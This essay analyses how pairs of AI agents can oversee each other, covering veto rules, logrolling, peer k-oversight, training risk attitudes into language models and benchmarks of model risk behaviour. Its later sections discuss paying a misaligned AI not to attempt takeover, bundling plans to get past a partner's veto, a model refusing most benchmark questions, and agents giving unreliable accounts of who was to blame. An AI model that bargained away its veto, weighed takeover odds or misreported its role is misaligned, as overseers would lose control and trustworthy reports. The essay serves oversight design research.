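Political scientists call this kind of exchange logrolling. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, distinguish explicit trades, in which voters exchange votes on separate issues, from implicit trades, in which someone bundles the issues into a single vote. They conclude that vote trading improves on voting without trade only under strong assumptions. One reason is that a trade affects people who had no part in it. In the retailer's case, these include the customers whose records it sells.

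Trading can even leave every voter worse off, as Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed. Their example has three voters and six proposals, with these values:

| Voter | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without vote trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one. Voters 2 and 3 can agree to defeat X and Y. Each gives up a proposal worth 2 and avoids one worth −4, so both their payoffs rise from 2 to 4, while voter 1's falls to −4. Voters 1 and 2 next defeat W and Z, and voters 1 and 3 then defeat T and V. Each deal benefits the two voters who make it, but at the end no proposal has passed and every voter's payoff is 0.

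With two agents and a veto rule, neither agent would knowingly accept a deal that made it worse off. But a system with three or more agents and majority voting could have this problem, even if each agent reasons perfectly about the trade it is considering.

There is some evidence that training helps language models find such trades. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a game in which two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls to illustrate how a model's negotiating strategy changed over rounds of training. The trained agent values the books but not the hat, and its partner values the hat but not the books, so each can give away something it doesn't want.

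Models without this kind of training can miss deals that would benefit everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each of which had to win as many points as possible for its own group. One representative asked for a particular plan, a second chose which plan to put to the vote, and then all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group received its fallback payoff.

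In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first instead offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. The first could have offered one worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have given its own group more than the requested plan and still left everyone better off than the fallback.

Ali ran two versions of each of 60 such games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. In one version, the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. That raised the number of mutually beneficial agreements from 6 to 31. Across both versions, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative whose group would have lost vetoed each of the other 83.

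The vetoes therefore worked very reliably, but the task was easy. Each voter saw its payoff under the offer next to its fallback, so it only had to compare two numbers. An agent reviewing a real plan would first have to work out what the plan would do. The missed deals offer less reassurance that agents won't bargain away their vetoes, because a simple count of who would gain made a large difference.

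In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, Ali compared voting rules. When the groups' interests conflicted, majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, each of which harmed one group. Requiring unanimity passed only two, and both helped everyone. The unanimity rule prevented the harm, but mostly by preventing any agreement.

A designer can make trades harder by having the agents judge each proposal separately and forbidding conditional approval, but someone could still write both projects into one plan. A fixed limit is harder to get around. If B must block any plan with a privacy loss above 3, it must do so however large the plan's benefits are. The limit should also apply to the total loss over a longer period. Otherwise, a proposer could split a project with a privacy loss of 4 into two projects with a loss of 2 each.

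### Two chances to catch a mistake

A second agent, whatever its preferences, can also catch the first agent's mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' errors.

They compare two ways of screening projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both screeners approve it, as under the veto rule. In a "polyarchy", a project that one screener rejects can still be approved by the other, as under the either-may-act rule. If each screener independently approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*).

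Suppose each agent approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The veto rule passes 81% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones. The either-may-act rule passes 99% and 36%. (The 4% rises if the agents tend to miss the same cases.)

The veto rule therefore raises the share of good projects that the organisation loses from 10% to 19%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many projects are good and how much damage the bad ones do. The next table uses a hypothetical 1,000 projects, 900 good and 100 bad, and counts each good project as worth 1.

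| Who decides | Good projects carried out | Bad projects carried out | Total value if a bad project costs 2 | Total value if a bad project costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 810 | 20 | 770 | 410 |
| Two agents, veto rule | 729 | 4 | 721 | 649 |
| Two agents, either-may-act rule | 891 | 36 | 819 | 171 |

Sah and Stiglitz compare the rules by looking only at projects that one agent approves and the other rejects, because the rules give the same result when the agents agree. In this example there are 194 such projects, 162 good and 32 bad. The organisation should reject them if the damage from a bad project is more than about five times the benefit of a good one, and otherwise accept them.

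Compared with a single agent, the veto rule stops 16 more bad projects but also blocks 81 more good ones, while the either-may-act rule allows 81 more good projects and 16 more bad ones. Both rules therefore break even with a single agent when the harm from 16 bad projects equals the benefit from 81 good ones. Unless the second agent costs too much, one of the two rules is always at least as good as a single agent.

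But the designer could also make the single agent stricter. Suppose the agent scores each project and approves those that score high enough, and that the scores of good and bad projects follow bell curves of equal width. To approve only 4% of bad projects, the single agent would have to set a standard that only about 65% of good ones met. The pair approves 81% of good ones. Two independent opinions contain more information than one, so a pair can stop as many bad projects while rejecting fewer good ones.

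This is a stronger case for pairing agents than the one with bold and cautious agents, because it doesn't require the agents to have different preferences. Different preferences might even make pairing less useful if one agent is so bold that it approves almost everything, since the designer would learn little from its opinion.

### What happens when the agents know about each other

The calculation so far assumes that an agent judges projects the same way whether or not it has a partner. Sah and Stiglitz also consider screeners that adjust their standards. In a hierarchy, each screener knows that the other will check the same project, so it can be less strict. In a polyarchy, each knows that its approval is final and that the other has already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it should be stricter.

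If the second check led each agent to approve 97% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, the veto rule would pass 94% of good projects and 16% of bad ones. The pair would still be slightly safer than one agent that approves 20% of bad projects, but it would have given up most of the added protection to pass more good projects. This could be a sensible choice if the designer wanted it, but not if they had expected only 4% of bad projects to pass.

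Adjusting standards can also reverse the usual advice to use a veto when most projects are bad. Sah and Stiglitz consider a case in which a screener can set a standard high enough to stop every bad project. Suppose a screener that strict still approves half of the good projects, and only a quarter of all projects are good. In the best hierarchy, one screener uses this standard and the other is lenient enough to pass every good project, so half the good projects go ahead. In a polyarchy, both screeners can be strict, and three-quarters of the good projects and none of the bad ones go ahead.

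That result requires a test that bad projects never pass. Few reviewers of complicated plans will have one, but such tests sometimes exist for software. If two agents each approve a program only when given a valid proof that it is safe, and both check proofs correctly, there is little reason to require two proofs.

With more than two agents, a designer can choose a rule between these extremes, such as requiring three approvals out of five. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note, finds that organisations structured as pure hierarchies or pure polyarchies are usually not using the best structure available. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat committee size and the number of approvals required as choices that depend on the costs of errors and of further review.

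Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, applied this approach to 28 language models. The models cast 174,384 votes on whether to accept factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. In committees of three to nine members, setting the required number of approvals according to how serious wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections were reduced average losses by about 13% compared with always using a majority. The best number of approvals rose as wrongful acceptances became more serious.

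Even a unanimous vote can be misleading if nobody has the relevant information. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes a test in which three parties with overlapping private knowledge voted on changes to a shared model. When two parties' requirements conflicted, the only limit that all three would accept extended into an area where one party had no data. All three approved it, and it broke as many cases as it fixed.

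### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

A veto makes a system safer only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose two agents monitor a chemical plant, and each independently recommends a shutdown in 90% of real emergencies and 20% of false alarms. If a shutdown needs both agents' approval, the plant keeps running through 19% of real emergencies. If either agent can shut it down, the plant keeps running through only 1%, although it stops for 36% of false alarms.

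Letting either agent shut the plant down is the same as requiring both to approve keeping it open. Sah and Stiglitz make this point about projects that go ahead unless someone objects. If both screeners must object to stop a project, the results are the same as when one approval is enough to start it. A designer therefore has to decide what happens by default before deciding how many approvals to require.

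However, the two versions need different communication. An agent that can start a project alone doesn't need to tell anyone about the projects it has rejected, but an agent that can stop a project has to get its objection to whoever is carrying it out in time to stop it. The default also determines what happens if an agent crashes or fails to answer.

An agent that strongly dislikes losses will not necessarily act in an emergency. Suppose shutting down a plant would cost 30 and prevent a 10% chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 50. An agent that counts every loss at three times its size compares 90 with 150 and shuts the plant down. But if it measures outcomes against doing nothing, it may count the prevented loss as a gain of 50 and the shutdown as a loss of 90, and leave the plant running. The bold agent would shut the plant down either way.

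Tsebelis similarly argues that whether government policy should be hard to change depends on whether the existing policy is good. His example is the European Union's Council of Ministers, where every member government had a veto in practice until the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in 1987. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the members completed the single market within five years. Someone who wanted a single market would see the earlier vetoes as the problem, while someone who liked the previous arrangements would think the new voting rule failed to restrain change.

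A veto can preserve an error in an AI system too. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, requiring unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct repair. The alternative rule let a veto stand only if an independent tester had remeasured the disputed cases. This settled the conflicts, but the experiment used the true answers as the new measurements, so the tester could not be wrong. In practice, the rule's reliability would depend on the tester's accuracy.

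### Who could have prevented the harm?

An agent that wants to stop a bad plan also needs to be able to block every route to it. Tsebelis gives the example of President Mitterrand of France, who faced a right-wing majority in Parliament. When he refused to sign the government's ordinances, the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. An AI agent with a veto over bank transfers would have the same problem if its partner could spend the money by credit card.

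Mohsen and Naumov call an agent responsible for a harm if it could at some point have guaranteed a safe result on its own. Two-oversight requires at least two responsible agents for every possible harm, and "peer *k*-oversight" requires at least *k*.

Sometimes nobody is responsible for a bad outcome. Suppose three factories must each put one load of pollutant into a lake, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The first factory can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. If the first chooses A and the second chooses C, the third cannot avoid killing the fish. The second factory could have chosen B, but then the third could still have killed the fish by choosing A. No factory acting alone could have guaranteed a safe result.

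The division of control matters as well as the number of agents. If one agent controls the second and third factories, the problem is solved, because that agent can always use the two lakes that the first factory left clean. The problem remains if one agent controls the first and second factories instead, since the agent controlling the third can still choose the wrong lake.

Mohsen and Naumov's six-factory example also works with three agents, each of which directs one of the first three factories and one of the last three. At least two of the agents are then responsible for any harm. When two agents direct three factories each, the second doesn't have to spread its loads evenly. Its factories have the same choices of lake as the first three, so it can send each load to the lake that the matching factory among the first three did not use. Every lake then receives exactly two loads, fewer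 than the four needed to kill the fish.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that wherever *k*-oversight is possible, *k* agents are enough, so two-oversight never needs more than two. Adding more agents may still be useful for other reasons.

The proof also provides a method for assigning control. Draw a map of every position the system can reach, with arrows for the possible moves, and then number the positions as follows:

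1. Give 0 to every harmful outcome and to every position from which harm is unavoidable.
2. Give 1 to every remaining position that is one move away from a position numbered 0. Also give 1 to any position whose moves all lead to positions that already have numbers.
3. Repeat with 2, 3 and so on, until there are no more positions to number. Safe outcomes never receive a number, so treat them as infinite.

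If every starting position has a number of at least *k*, the designer can achieve *k*-oversight by giving agent 1 control of the positions numbered 1, agent 2 control of those numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. From every position where an agent has a choice, at least one move doesn't lower the number, and no move lowers it by more than one. A route to harm must therefore pass through every number from *k* down to 0, and each time the number drops, the agent in control could have chosen a move that didn't lower it. If any starting position has a number below *k*, no division of control can achieve *k*-oversight.

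In the three-factory example, the starting position has the number 1, so no arrangement can make two agents responsible for every harm. The designer would have to change the choices themselves, for instance by building a treatment plant.

The same analysis compares the veto and either-may-act rules when two agents vote in turn on a harmful action. Under the veto rule, each can prevent the action by voting no, so the pair has two-oversight. Under the either-may-act rule, if the first agent approves, the harm follows whatever the second does. Neither agent is responsible, because the second might have voted yes even if the first had voted no. If inaction is the harmful choice, only the either-may-act rule gives two-oversight.

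It may seem odd not to hold the first agent responsible when its approval caused the harm. Mohsen and Naumov discuss another definition, under which the responsible agent is the one that removed the last chance of a safe outcome. But when agents act in turn, at most one of them can do that in any sequence of actions, so two agents can never both be responsible for the same harm under this definition. It may be better for assigning blame afterwards than for designing a system in which one agent can make up for another's failure.

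Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the map. But the map can be enormous. If six factories each choose between two options, there are 64 possible sequences of choices, and with 30 such decisions there are more than a billion. A designer would probably need to apply the method to a simplified map, such as one that covers only payments or changes to access rights, and make sure that agents could not cause the same harm in a way the map left out.

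The method also needs a list of harmful outcomes and assumes that agents know their position on the map. Even then, it shows only that the agents could prevent a harm, not that they would want to.

Agents that do care can still fail if they misunderstand each other's preferences. Suppose that spreading its loads evenly costs either agent 10, and that dead fish count as a loss of 30 to the first agent but only 5 to the second. The first agent might save money by putting two loads in one lake, expecting its partner to avoid that lake. The second agent then finds it cheaper to let the fish die. If the first agent had known this, it would have paid to save them. If the agent that cares more had gone second, it would have seen what its partner had done and saved the fish.

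## Can an AI agent be given a risk attitude that holds?

The calculations so far assume an agent that always gives losses triple weight. A developer trying to build that agent from a language model can tell the model to be cautious, train it on examples of caution, or change the reward it learns from.

The easiest way to give an agent a risk attitude is to instruct it, because this doesn't require changing the underlying model. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", which they call a constitution, and put it in the prompts of four models. All four followed it easily. But the caution lasts only while the text is in the prompt, and a later instruction can contradict it.

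The constitution also set a numerical target, the utility function

*u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−0.01*x*)

where *x* is the agent's wealth in dollars. An agent with this function values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it would rather have a sure $40 but would turn down a sure $37. Its caution doesn't depend on how much it already has, unlike that of the square-root agent described earlier.

Training puts the caution into the model itself. The obvious way is to train the model on gambles paired with the right answers, and Dhoot and colleagues used 1,000 such pairs for comparison. Their own method, character training, uses two copies of a model, only one of which has the constitution in its prompt. The copy without it answers open-ended questions about subjects such as personal finance, and training pushes it towards answers the other copy would be likely to give. The training includes no menus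 of gambles with stated odds.

A model trained on gambles may learn little more than to recognise the format of the question. A reviewer with this fault would be cautious only when a plan resembled its training questions. To check for this, the researchers hid the decision inside a longer piece of work, made the model act through a software tool, replaced the odds with words such as "likely", or removed the menu of options. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles worked at least as well as character training. However, when there was no menu and the model had to divide up a budget, the gamble-trained models often staked all of it.

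Character training also had faults. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles that the target agent would narrowly accept. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

The third method changes the reward. A developer could subtract three points instead of one for each unit of harm, or make training concentrate on the worst results. Suppose one version of a model scores 10 on nine tasks and −50 on a tenth, while another scores 3 on all ten. Ordinary training favors the first version, which averages 4, but training based only on the worst tenth of results favors the second. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on its worst results earned more reward on the hardest prompts than models trained in other ways.

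That method fixes the level of caution during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single model to accept the level as an input. A designer could then create both agents in a pair from one model by giving them different settings, but anyone able to change a setting could remove the difference between them. Both methods also depend on what the reward measures, so a model that has learned to avoid its worst answers to difficult prompts may not have learned to refuse a risky payment.

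### What current models do with a coin flip

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They repeated each choice 50 times and looked for the sure amount at which the model stopped gambling. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 but takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. A lower score means more caution.

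OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards neutrality, from a score of 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models also gave more consistent answers. For three of the four frontier models the researchers tested most thoroughly, rewording the question or reordering the options made almost no difference.

The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. When the researchers repeated the same question, its switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the others. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its own figures show the opposite.)

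Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are steady because they always pick the option with the higher expected value, a calculation that doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Older models could usually do this calculation too, but they often chose differently because of details of the situation. Among answers that followed expected value, the share in which OpenAI's model ignored those details altogether rose from 35% to 93% between an older generation and a newer one.

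This makes it harder for a designer to get different risk attitudes by buying agents from different companies. Two models that maximise expected value will make the same choice whenever they agree on the odds and payoffs.

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found much more variety among 50 models, many of them older and smaller. In one of their five tasks, a model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet everything. Some models did, while others bet little or nothing. Models that described themselves as risk-averse tended to take fewer risks in the other tasks.

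### Caution as a side effect

Ouyang and colleagues also found that a developer can change a model's risk attitude without meaning to. They trained a small Mistral model on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05 when it had $10 to bet with, and from $58.75 to zero when it had $100. Across five models, a 10% rise in ethics scores reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%.

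They then tried to reverse the effect by telling the models which attitude to adopt. The table shows the average bet out of $10.

| Version of the Mistral model | Instruction to love risk | Instruction to be neutral | Instruction to avoid risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ethical training | 8.16 | 7.16 | 1.78 |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 9.00 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| Trained on all three qualities | 0 | 0 | 0 |

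Ouyang and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot easily override the caution. The last row supports this, but the middle row doesn't, since the harmless version took even more risk than the original when told to love risk. A model that bets nothing under any instruction may also have stopped responding to the question properly. The same training cut its score on a sentiment recognition test from 70% to 17%, although the other four models had no such drop.

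Ethical training may make agents more cautious as a side effect for some models and training data, but a designer can't rely on it to do so. If it always had this effect, the newest models should be very cautious, because developers put a lot of effort into their safety, but Mikaelson and colleagues mostly found the reverse.

### Larger stakes and real tasks

A company will probably test an agent on small decisions before trusting it with big ones. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore repeated their test with gambles whose average payoffs ranged from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. The next table shows how much of that average a model would give up in exchange for a guaranteed payment.

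| Model | Gamble worth $10 | Gamble worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of neutral | Within 4% of neutral |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 4 Maverick would show almost identical risk attitudes in a $10 test, but they may differ when millions of dollars are at stake. It is at least reassuring that none of these models became less cautious as the stakes rose.

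A pair of agents may only need the more cautious one to stay more cautious than the other. Ouyang and colleagues compared how models ranked at the original stakes and at 10 and 100 times those stakes. The original ranking explained 73% and 95% of the variation in the later rankings in a task about dividing money between shares and bonds, but only 46% and 51% in the betting task. At 46%, about a quarter of all pairs of models would typically have swapped order.

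Realistic scenarios change models' risk attitudes more than rewording does. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 scenarios about subjects such as medicine, farming and the model's own computing power. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one scenario, the model could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept a coin flip that would set that number at 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. Gemini and GPT-5.6 calculated that the coin flip would give 45 on average, and they chose it even when the guaranteed number was 34.

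Opus 5's choice looks like risk aversion, but its explanation suggests that it doesn't count more autonomy as a gain. If so, it would also turn down a guaranteed 80. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's method cannot distinguish a dislike of risk from a different view of what the outcomes are worth. For oversight, this kind of refusal might be more useful than risk aversion, because the model would still refuse if the gamble were made safer.

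Cautious choices were also steadier when the scenario stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing if a measurement fell too low. Rewording these scenarios moved the switching point by 1% to 6% of the gap between the gamble's two outcomes, compared with 15% to 24% in scenarios where the model had to decide how bad a low result was. A designer who wants a dependable veto should probably state the limit instead of relying on the agent's general caution.

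Updating a model can change its behaviour more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, declined to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A safety filter seems to have caused the refusals. Under a veto rule that counts silence as a no, this agent would look extremely cautious, even though it was reacting to the order of the options.

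Even the best results on the lottery benchmark come only from gambles with even odds, whereas reviewers are most needed for plans with a small chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does when it can act, and cite evidence that models' stated preferences are only weakly related to their behaviour as agents. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that people's hypothetical choices are also a poor guide to what they actually do, and that different ways of measuring someone's risk attitude often give conflicting results.

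### Whose attitude should an agent have?

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to choose an AI agent's attitude to risk. If the agent is a "proxy agent" that represents its user, it should copy the user's attitude. If it is an "off-the-shelf tool" for getting good results, its developer should set its attitude or keep it within narrow limits.

Copying the user's risk attitude respects reasonable differences in how much risk people will accept. Someone who would never put her savings into a single company has grounds for complaint if her agent does so, even if the shares go up. Human assistants often agree with their clients on how much risk to take. Lawyers have less freedom, because professional rules limit what they may do for any client.

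The case for limits is that users can be reckless and other people may bear the losses. Reckless agents also expose their developer to legal claims and damage its reputation. If an agent takes a risk that neither its user nor its developer intended, it may be unclear who should be responsible for the result. Copying a user's attitude is also difficult in practice, because the agent has to learn it from unreliable evidence. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with a few broad classes of risk attitude instead of modeling each person exactly.

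A promising pair for mutual oversight would combine an agent that copies the user's risk attitude with one whose caution the developer has fixed. The first would propose plans that suit the user, and the second would veto those that put other people at too much risk. Two agents that copy the same user would be a poor choice because they would have the same attitude.

A designer would have to test the second agent on decisions that affect other people. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 switched at almost the same point in the benchmark when the tokens were for the model itself (9.60 and 9.50), but when the tokens were for a person, Kimi K3 switched at 7.76 and Sonnet 5 at 9.48. Four of the nine models, including Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, did not meaningfully distinguish between recipients.

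### Paying an AI not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) argues that developers should make AIs risk-averse about resources as a second line of defence. A risk-averse AI that turned out to have harmful goals might still prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt to take control.

Paying a risk-neutral AI not to seize resources would be too expensive. If it believed it had a 1% chance of seizing resources worth $10 trillion, it would take $100 billion to make it give up the attempt. An AI with the utility function that Dhoot and colleagues used would be far cheaper to pay, because its utility never rises above zero, however rich it becomes. The next table assumes that the AI loses nothing if its attempt fails and that the prize for success is unlimited.

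| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Sure payment that is worth as much to the AI |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1 |
| 50% | $69 |
| 90% | $230 |
| 99% | $461 |
| 99.99% | $921 |

The AI also has to believe that it will be paid. If it puts the chance of payment at 90% and the chance of a successful takeover at 50%, the payment needed rises from $69 to $81. If it instead puts the chance of a successful takeover at 95%, no payment is large enough. Forethought accepts that the argument fails for AIs that are nearly certain to succeed, but hopes that developers could pay earlier, weaker systems to reveal their harmful goals and to do the research needed to make later systems safe.

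One critic objected that this would remove "warning shots", the failed rebellions that might alert people to the danger, so that the first AI to rebel would be one that nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI that accepted payment for evidence of its own harmful goals would provide a similar warning without the damage. This is a fair answer for researchers, who could study the evidence, but governments might not react as strongly to a paid confession as to an actual attack.

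A more basic doubt is whether the training would work, since developers can offer an AI real gambles for small sums but not for control of the world. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives two main reasons for hope: many different degrees of risk aversion would be good enough, and risk aversion is easy to reward accurately. When a critic doubted that it would carry over to superintelligent systems, Thornley replied that he was unsure too, but thought the chance was high enough to be worth trying.

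Current models are far from what the proposal needs. Claude Sonnet 5 would settle for a guaranteed payment of about $7.6 million instead of a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million, while the agent in the table would settle for $5,000,069. Nobody had trained Sonnet 5 to meet this target, but in earlier work that Dhoot and colleagues build on, training on small gambles carried over only partly to much larger ones.

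Even if the training worked, it might not produce a good reviewer. The proposal concerns the AI's own resources, and an agent can be careful with its own money while caring little about its user's. In the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, the Gemma models' caution carried over strongly to computing time but less strongly to lives saved and to money for a user. Those last two are closer to what a reviewer has to protect.

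An agent that is cheap for its developer to pay is also cheap for its partner to bribe, like the president in the budget model who had little to lose. Offering more than the briber would barely help, because $500 already gives this agent more than 99% of the extra utility it could get from any payment. The developer would instead have to make its promise more believable than the briber's.

### How large a difference, and for how long?

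In the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 switched at 7.98 tokens when it chose for a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50. If these two models reviewed the same gamble for a person, they would disagree only when the sure alternative was worth between about 8 and 9.5 tokens, so the second agent's risk attitude would add nothing outside that range.

A change in the test's format could also nearly erase a difference of 1.5 tokens. In the basic version of the test, showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time changed its switching point by up to 1.46 tokens. A designer would therefore want either a much larger difference or an agent that gives steadier answers, and would have to check for both in the kind of work the pair will do.

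Users will also try to weaken the difference in risk attitude between agents. A user who wants a plan approved can tell the cautious agent to be bold. When Ouyang and colleagues did this with the harmless version of the Mistral model, it bet $9 out of $10. A risk attitude probably withstands such instructions better when it comes from training than when it comes from a prompt. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier research in which models with a trained character withstood hostile prompts better than models given a similar character in their instructions.

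These studies mostly put each question to a model afresh, so it is harder to judge from them whether a risk attitude would hold through a long conversation with a partner. In a working pair, the cautious agent might read hundreds of messages from a partner that sees no problem. A designer could test whether either agent's risk attitude shifts by giving both the same gambles before and after a long joint task. Under the veto rule, the cautious agent's switching point matters most, since the pair can take any risk it has come to accept.

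## What happened when AI agents with different attitudes or roles were paired?

The most direct test so far is a foraging game with a predator. Okada and colleagues had 800 agents play it alone first, to see how each behaved without a partner, and then in pairs. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from Meta, and differed only in their personas.

In each round, an agent chose one of nine positions in a line. Position 1 was worth 1 point, position 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for position 9. But the predator waited at the far end, and the closer an agent went, the more likely the predator was to catch it, which cost 10 points. The agents knew the payoffs but had to learn the risks from experience. (There were two predators, one more dangerous than the other.)

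After 120 rounds alone, each agent played 60 more with a partner. The two chose their positions privately, and the game applied the averaging rule, rounding up. They then saw each other's choices and shared the outcome, but exchanged no messages. The next table gives the results for 100 pairs of each kind and for the same agents' last 60 rounds alone.

| Who played | Rounds in which the predator caught them | Average position | Average points per round for each agent |
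|---|---|---|---|
| Averse, alone | 14.5% | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Neutral, alone | 26.6% | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| Risky, alone | 58.1% | 7.2 | 14.7 |
| Averse with neutral | 25.5% | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| Averse with risky | 41.7% | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Neutral with risky | 43.7% | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| Risky with risky | 56.0% | 7.1 | 15.7 |

The predator caught risky agents in 58% of rounds when they played alone and in 42% when they played with an averse partner. It caught averse agents in 15% of rounds when they played alone and in 42% when they played with a risky partner. Pairing therefore helped the risky agents less than it hurt the averse ones. Over 100 rounds, the predator would catch one agent of each type about 73 times in total if they played alone and about 83 times if they played together.

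Having a partner made little difference by itself. The predator caught risky agents almost as often when they were paired with each other as when they played alone. Okada and colleagues also paired 100 agents that had no persona, and the capture rate for these agents fell only from 23.8% to 23.3%. The difference in attitude must therefore have restrained the risky agents.

However, most of the pull on the risky agent came from the averaging rule. The averse agent didn't have to persuade its partner or even judge its partner's choice. A line of code that always chose position 3 would probably have pulled the risky agent back at least as far.

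### Who gave way

The risk-averse agents weakened the restraint by moving towards their partners' positions. Alone, the risk-averse and risky agents in these pairs chose positions that averaged 5.21. Together, they chose positions that averaged 5.67, about 0.46 higher, and the rounding-up rule added another 0.19, bringing the result to 5.86.

People behave differently in this game than the agents do. The next table compares the agents with 764 people from an earlier experiment. It shows how many positions, on average across all pairs, the more cautious and the bolder member moved towards each other.

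| Players | Cautious member | Bold member |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| AI agents | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The cautious agents may have learned more about the risk rather than lost their caution. An averse agent that had spent most of its time around position 3 knew little about the risk at position 6. Playing with a risky partner gave it 60 rounds of evidence, and it earned about twice as many points per round as before. Okada and colleagues also found that agents were more likely to compromise when doing so increased their rewards.

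The averse agents' persona instructed them to believe that the best choice is the one with "the highest average payoff" and to weigh gains and losses evenly. It did not instruct them to avoid risk. An agent following these instructions should move forward once it learns that doing so has the higher average payoff.

Okada and colleagues called these agents averse because of how they behaved. They dropped two other personas that explicitly told agents to avoid risk, because every agent given one stayed at position 1 in every round. On their scale, where 1 means risk-neutral, the averse agents scored 0.33, the neutral ones 0.70 and the risky ones 1.40. The average person scored 0.74, so a "neutral" agent was about as cautious as a typical human player.

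The agents also responded less than people to what had just happened. For each position that separated them from their partner, people moved about 0.37 of a position closer in the next round, compared with 0.08 for agents. After being caught, people chose a position about 0.36 lower than they would have after a success, compared with 0.04 for agents. When one person moved towards their partner, the partner tended to move too, but there was no clear sign of this among agents. A risky agent that hardly reacts to being caught is unlikely to learn much from a cautious partner.

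Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player gave to its partner's likely choice, from 0 (ignoring the partner) to 1 (aligning fully with the partner). People averaged 0.34 and AI agents 0.21. The average was only 0.12 when averse agents were paired with risky ones, and zero when neutral agents were. The agents therefore gave less weight to their partners' choices in the pairs where a difference in attitude could have contributed most.

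About a quarter of the agents had a negative weight, meaning they tried to cancel out their partner's influence. The averaging rule encourages this. If a cautious agent wants the pair to end up at position 4 and expects its partner to choose 7, it should choose 1. Under a rule that sent the pair to the lower of the two choices, it could choose 4.

After each round, the agents privately divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. When the predator caught the pair, people who had chosen the safer position took 30% of the blame. Agents in the same situation took 43%, even though their partner had pulled them forward. Agents split the responsibility equally in 74% of rounds, so an operator who asked the averse agent what went wrong would often be told that both agents were equally responsible. It was also hard to tell from their answers how willing they were to compromise,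 and Okada and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of self-report to oversee agents.

### If being caught cost more

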